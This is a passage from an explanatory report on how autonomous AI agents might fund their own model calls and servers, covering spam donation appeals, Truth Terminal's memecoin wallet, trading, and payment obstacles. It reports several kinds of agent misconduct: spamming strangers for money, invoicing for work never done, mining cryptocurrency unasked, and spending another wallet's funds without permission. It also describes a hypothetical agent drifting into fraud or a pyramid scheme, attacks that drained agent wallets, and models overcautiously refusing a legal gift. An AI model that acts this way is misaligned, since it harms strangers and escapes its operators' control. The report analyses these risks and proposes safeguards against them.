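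Most of the agents offered something in return. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen messages in three days, many offering research for around $25. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI welfare, counted about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all mentioned his research, and most asked for a donation or paid work. Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo and said the company had found no human directing the emails. iLands then added an unsubscribe link.

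No report names an agent whose appeal raised money from a stranger. Koebler (2026), in *Viral AI Agents Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are*, quotes emails he had received from agents by December, after months of these appeals. One agent offered an article about earning nothing in 78 days. Another wrote that all its tokens had come from its owner and that "Strangers have paid me zero." A third agent's only sale was to the person who created the agent.

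These are the agents' own statements, and an agent that had received money would have less reason to write about its failure, so a few small gifts could have gone unreported. But Koebler has hundreds of these emails, and if begging worked well, some of the agents would probably have mentioned it.

After Koebler asked the company for comment, Tang brought back some iLands agents that had run out of money, although they belonged to users. An abandoned agent could be rescued the same way, but only if the company chose to help, and the same company can presumably switch the agent off.

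The example agent would need 16 gifts of $20 each month. If one in every thousand strangers it emailed gave $20, it would have to send 16,000 emails a month, or more than 500 a day. Email providers blocked one of the agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial for sending too many emails, so the example agent might lose its inbox long before it raised enough money.

### Who controlled Truth Terminal's money?

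Truth Terminal received much larger gifts. Walker's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) describes it as a bot that posts on X, created by Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher. Ayrey built it on the open-weight model Llama 70B and gave it limited autonomy to post, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

The technology investor Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024, enough to run the example agent for almost 13 years. According to Index.vn, the bot's messages focused on buying a yacht, and turned to cheaper yachts after Ayrey explained that $50,000 wasn't enough.

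In October 2024 an anonymous user created GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke) inspired by the bot's posts, and sent some to the bot's wallet. The coin's price depends mostly on how much attention it gets. Someone on X encouraged the bot to discuss GOAT, and the price rose as the bot did so.

The journalist Ettinger reported that month that the wallet held nearly half a million dollars donated to the project by memecoin traders. Index.vn, a weaker source, later put the figure at $40 million. The wallet's present value is unclear. A memecoin can lose most of its price in weeks, and a large holder can push the price down by selling, so even an accurate valuation might overstate what the coins would fetch.

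Ayrey said at the time that he managed Truth Terminal's wallet, although Qu and colleagues describe the bot as managing it itself. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes him as saying he would transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity and leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to decide what to do with them. The bot could produce only text and memes, so it couldn't trade the coins.

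A year later Ayrey was still setting up a non-profit foundation to protect the bot's autonomy and safety until governments gave AI formal legal status, according to TBS Graduates' *Meet Truth Terminal*. If he had died before finishing, Truth Terminal's server bill could have gone unpaid despite the millions in its wallet, unless somebody else had the key. A foundation would help because it can replace whoever runs it if that person dies.

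Other agents would find this hard to repeat. Qu and colleagues point out that most agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets rely on a single source of income, usually a memecoin, which makes them vulnerable when a platform changes its rules. If X had banned Truth Terminal, the bot would have lost the audience that gave its coins much of their value.

### Could an agent trade for a living?

An agent that already has some money could try to live on trading profits. With $10,000, the example agent would need a return of 3.2% every 30 days, after fees, to cover its $320 in costs. With $600, it would need 53%. With $100,000, it would need only about 4% a year, which it might get from a safe investment without trading.

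Trading fees raise the return the agent needs. If it traded its whole $10,000 once a day and each trade cost 0.1%, it would pay about $300 in fees every 30 days, so it would need to make about 6.2% before fees instead of 3.2%.

In late 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for a little over two weeks. The best gained about 22%, another made a small profit, and the other four each lost 30% or more. The best model's $2,200 profit would have paid the example agent's bills for nearly seven months, but these results don't include the cost of the model calls. Qu and colleagues see this as a general problem with tests of agents, which rarely measure revenue and running costs together.

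A contest like this usually produces a winner who made money, whether or not any of the models can trade well. If six models had no skill and each had an even chance of finishing ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1 - 0.5^6 \approx 98\%.$$

It can take many years to tell skill from luck. Suppose an agent really can earn 3.2% a month on average, but its monthly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a measure of how far they typically stray from the average. After $n$ months, the average return has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{n}$. For an average of 3.2% to be two standard errors above zero, the agent needs

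$$n \geq \left(\frac{2 \times 20}{3.2}\right)^2 \approx 156 \text{ months},$$

or 13 years.

An agent without skill would do better to leave its money alone. Its $10,000 would pay for about 31 months of running costs. If its trades gain nothing on average, then the bills it pays can't, on average, add up to more than the $10,000 it started with. If $N$ is the number of months it survives,

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \leq \frac{10{,}000}{320} \approx 31.$$

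A few lucky agents would last much longer than 31 months, but others would stop much sooner, and fees would reduce the average. Losses also raise the return an agent needs to cover the same bills. If the example agent lost half its money, it would need to earn 6.4% a month.

A trading agent can also lose its money through a mistake or an attack. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an OpenClaw agent, Lobstar Wilde, that sent somebody tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. That amount would have kept the example agent running for 115 years. An attacker got another agent, AIxbt, to send $100,000 worth of cryptocurrency.

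### Why might an agent turn to fraud or theft?

An agent could commit crimes without anyone giving it a criminal goal. Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The operator might be thinking of trading, but the agent launches a pyramid scheme, because nothing in the instruction rules it out. An agent could also seek money even if its instructions don't mention it, since money is useful for almost every goal.

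Qu and colleagues describe a more gradual process, in which an agent that keeps adjusting its methods to earn more may discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. If it keeps whatever pays best, it can end up doing things its operator never intended. An abandoned agent has no operator to notice the first bad step.

One of Bottleneck Labs' agents, told to make as much money as possible, has already invoiced strangers for work it hadn't done. Marino and Juels also report that researchers at Alibaba found an agent mining cryptocurrency (using computing power to earn coins) without being asked.

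In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a research model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had spent cryptocurrency from a third party's wallet without permission (Ishtiaque, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol AI Model Spent Unauthorized ETH to Deploy Smart Contract*). The model was trying to put a program on a blockchain and had run out of money (Jones, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet’s Sepolia Test Funds*). The coins came from a test network, where developers try out software, so the loss was probably trivial. But an agent that did the same with real coins to pay its server bill would be stealing.

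Qu and colleagues expect models trained to respect legal and ethical limits to be less likely to choose crime, even when it pays more. They don't think training can prevent every case, because an agent may run for a long time under constant pressure to earn, in situations its training didn't cover. In the free beer experiment, several models refused a legal gift, which suggests that training can also make models very cautious about money.

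Marino and Juels want developers to test whether models tend to run scams or hide transactions before giving them access to cryptocurrency. They also suggest limits on how much an agent can hold and spend, wallets that need a human's signature, and human approval for unusual payments. Qu and colleagues would add monitoring for programs that buy computing power in unusual ways.

Some of these measures would also stop harmless abandoned agents. If a wallet needs the operator's signature, the agent can't spend from it after the operator dies. This may be a reasonable tradeoff, since an outsider can't easily tell which abandoned agents will stay harmless.

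It is less certain how well outside controls would work. Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency makes an agent's crimes unusually hard to stop, because no bank can block the payments and addresses don't carry names. They accept that this argument has gaps. Most blockchains are public, so investigators can follow the money, and companies that exchange cryptocurrency for dollars can identify their customers. An agent that has to buy model calls and rent a server is more exposed to these controls than one that only moves coins between wallets.

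Crime could also get an agent suspended sooner. If fraud raised the example agent's monthly risk of suspension from the 2% used earlier to 30%, the average time until suspension would fall from 50 months to just over three.

### Turning money into model calls and a server

Money from any of these sources still has to reach the companies that keep the agent running. Suppose a well-wisher sends the example agent $10,000 worth of a memecoin. The agent must find a buyer, and could get much less than $10,000. If its model provider and host accept only cards, it must also turn the proceeds into ordinary money and load that money onto a card. Exchanges that convert the proceeds often have to identify their customers, and the operator may no longer be available to provide a passport.

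An agent doesn't need a card to pay a service that accepts cryptocurrency, but it may be unable to spend its money there if the service suspends its account. A stablecoin's issuer might also freeze the agent's coins if they were stolen, even if the agent knew nothing about the theft.

The money can also arrive too late. The security expert Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published an email from a writer that described itself as an agent called Tenner. It had $4.75 in a wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. It reported that no identity check had stopped it in 20 hours, because other obstacles came first. Stripe, PayPal and the freelance sites it considered would have taken about two days to pay out. A job market for agents let it join without ID, but the only job that paid quickly enough required a stake of $13.27 for a reward of $10.50. (Nobody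 confirmed that an agent wrote the email, and Schneier accepted that it was possibly a person.)

A two-day delay would matter to the example agent too. If it had $10 of credit left on Monday morning and somebody paid it that day, the credit would run out on Tuesday morning and the money would arrive on Wednesday. The agent could resume work then if it had a way to buy more credit and its server was still running.

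An iLands agent can keep running more easily, because the platform supplies its infrastructure and lets it spend its earnings on tokens. The example agent has to pay both OpenRouter and its host. Even if it managed to put $3,000 of its gift into an OpenRouter account, it would soon stop running if the only way to pay the host was the operator's cancelled card.
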